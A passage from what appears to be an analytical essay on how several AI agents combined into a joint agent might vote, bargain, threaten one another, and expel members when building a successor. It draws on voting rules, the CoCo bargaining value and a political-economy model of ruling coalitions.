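| Random ballot | No threshold, since each extra percentage point of the votes adds a point to P's chance |

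Under the Borda rule, M always scores 2 per unit of weight because everybody ranks it second, while P scores three times One's share, so P overtakes M only when One's share exceeds two-thirds. Under the random ballot, any increase in weight is worth something, so One always has a reason to seek more. Under pairwise majority, One has a strong reason to get from 45 to 51 per cent and no reason to go further. Two and Three can see how close One is and have an equally strong reason to stop it.

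### Threats

An agent can also improve its position by making the fight worse for the others. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses the CoCo value, a bargaining solution that assumes a common unit of utility. Each party's payoff depends on contests in which the parties split into two coalitions, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's.

With two parties, each gets half of the largest total they can achieve together, plus half the difference between their contest results if it did better in the contest, or minus that amount if it did worse. Suppose two agents can make 100 units by cooperating and 40 each by working alone. Their contest results are equal, so they get 50 each. If the first agent could give up 5 of its own units to destroy 20 of the second's, the contest would end at 35 to 20. The difference would be 15, so the first agent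 would get 57.5 units and the second 42.5. The first agent would gain 7.5 units from being able to destroy the second's units, without having to do it.

Threats also weaken the protection an ordinal agent gets from its ranking. Suppose One builds a weapon that gives any fight a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything, which all three agents rank last. Accepting P would guarantee that Two avoids that outcome, but fighting would not. Fighting therefore no longer stochastically dominates accepting P, so Two cannot decide from its ranking alone whether to refuse.

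Two may still much prefer a fight with such a small risk of catastrophe. But the agents can no longer delete P using rankings alone, and without that step their rules give different results again. The weapon also has a disadvantage for One, because One's ranking no longer rules out accepting R. Whether One gains depends on how much each agent fears the catastrophe, which the rankings don't show.

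Bostrom could forbid his delegates to blackmail one another. Rivals could try to agree on a no-deal outcome that ignores threats, such as what each would achieve if left alone, but they would then have to decide what counts as a threat. Destroying another agent's factories at one's own expense clearly counts. Refusing to sell it electricity may be a threat or an ordinary commercial decision, and the seller may have built its power station only because it expected to charge for the electricity. An agent could also adopt a policy of refusing to give in to threats. This removes a rival's reason for making them, but only if the rival learns of the policy in time and believes it.

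### Expelling a member

Even if the agents agree on the rule and the weights, they still face the problem of ensemble stability from the Boston workshops. When the joint agent builds a successor, One and Two could use their 80 per cent of the votes to exclude Three.

Two members who expel a third might regret it. In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled ruling groups whose members can expel one another. In the simplest version, any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can expel everybody else, and the survivors divide the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power. Some survivors can then expel others in the same way, because nobody can make a binding promise not to expel an ally. Members look ahead, so they join an expulsion only if they expect to survive the ones that follow.

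Two would refuse to help One expel Three, because One would then hold 45 of the remaining 80 votes and could expel Two. Three would refuse to join One against Two, or Two against One, because its partner would then have a majority. No expulsion gets a majority, so all three agents stay. If Two looked only one step ahead, it would help expel Three and then lose everything itself.

Four agents with weights of 30, 27, 25 and 18 are less secure, because a group of three can expel the fourth and remain stable. The table shows the possible groups of three.

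| Remaining members | Combined power | Share of the strongest remaining member |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 27, 25 | 82 | 37% |
| 30, 27, 18 | 75 | 40% |
| 30, 25, 18 | 73 | 41% |
| 27, 25, 18 | 70 | 39% |

Every group has enough votes to expel the missing agent, and none contains a member with a majority, so none would shrink further. Each agent prefers to belong to the group with the least combined power, because that gives it the largest share of the benefits. The three weaker agents all do best in the last group, so the model predicts that they will expel the strongest agent. The agent with 18 gains the most influence. Before the expulsion, its vote could never change the result of a yes-or-no motion, because any two of the others had a majority. Afterwards, any two of the remaining three have a majority, so its vote can decide the result.

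In this model, an agent can be better off with less power. If the agent with 30 cut its own power to 26, the agent with 27 would become the strongest and the others would expel that agent instead. The agent with 27 has the same reason to weaken itself first. Agents that expect expulsions therefore have a reason to hide or discard power, whereas agents bargaining over weights have a reason to build it up.

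The model assumes that members cannot bind themselves, but AI agents may be able to do so where a junta cannot. One and Two could build a successor that settles every dispute by a lottery with odds of 45 to 35 and never votes on membership again. One's share would rise from 45 to 56 per cent and Two's from 35 to 44. Two would then have nothing to fear from One, so it would have no reason to protect Three. Binding commitments help rivals keep their promises, but they also make it safer to exclude somebody.

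### Supermajorities and vetoes

Requiring more than a simple majority to expel a member, an obvious safeguard, can leave Three worse off even if nobody can make binding promises.

| Share of the votes needed to expel | Can One and Two expel Three? | Could One then expel Two? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Yes | Yes | Two refuses, and Three stays |
| At least two thirds | Yes | No | One and Two expel Three |
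| More than 80% | No | No | Three stays |

If One and Two expel Three, One has 56 per cent of the remaining votes. That is a majority but less than two thirds, so under the two-thirds rule One cannot then expel Two, and Two can join in expelling Three without being expelled next. Three is safe only if One and Two cannot expel it without its consent.

Unanimity gives everybody this protection, but it can lead to deadlock. If three agents each approve 80 per cent of proposals independently, a majority approves 90 per cent of them and all three approve only 51 per cent. With ten agents, all of them would approve about 11 per cent. A single agent could also block a successor that would benefit everyone until the others gave it a concession. If the joint agent can carry on as it is, the others can wait, but if an outside rival is about to overtake it, they may have to give in.

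A group that decides by unanimity can still switch to a better rule if everyone agrees. In the six-motion example from vote trading, with values of 3 and 2, unanimity would defeat every motion and give each agent 6, while majority rule would pass them all and give each agent 8. All three agents would therefore vote to replace unanimity with majority rule, so in Gafni's terms unanimity is not safe from replacement here.

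The agents could limit the deadlock by requiring unanimity only for changes to the constitution, including building a successor, and deciding everything else by an ordinary vote. Gafni doubts that this division would hold by itself, because ordinary votes on budgets, appointments and emergencies can make the unanimity requirement ineffective. For example, One and Two could leave the clause about successors untouched but vote to give no computing time to the part of the system that works out what Three wants.

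The agents would also have to define a successor. A new AI trained to replace the joint agent is one, but a software update, a subordinate agent with a narrow task or a contract with an outside AI could have the same effect. If the definition is narrow, One and Two will look for something it omits. If it covers everything that might shift influence between members, it covers most decisions that matter, and the agents again need unanimity for them. The workshop participants thought they needed either a voting system that never excludes members, which they had not found, or a special rule for successors with a definition free of loopholes, which they considered hard to write.

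The definition could instead depend on the result, and require any successor to keep every member's ranking, weight and vote. This is easier to check, but a ranking copied into a more capable system may not keep its meaning. A successor with a better understanding of physics might need a new definition of a paperclip, and its designers could choose one that suits their own aims. Each member would want to inspect the new definition and be able to reject it, which again amounts to a veto.

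A participant in the *Polymath* thread pointed out that excluding members from a successor is almost the same as forming a permanent majority bloc. One and Two could settle their differences in private and then always cast their 80 votes together. Three would keep its ranking, weight and vote, but under majority rule they would never change a result.

A random ballot protects Three from a bloc on ordinary motions, because Three has a 20 per cent chance of deciding each one. But if the agents also used it for motions about membership, One alone would have a 45 per cent chance of expelling both of the others each time it tried, and an 83 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts. Agents that vote by lot therefore need a separate rule for successors even more than agents that vote by majority do.
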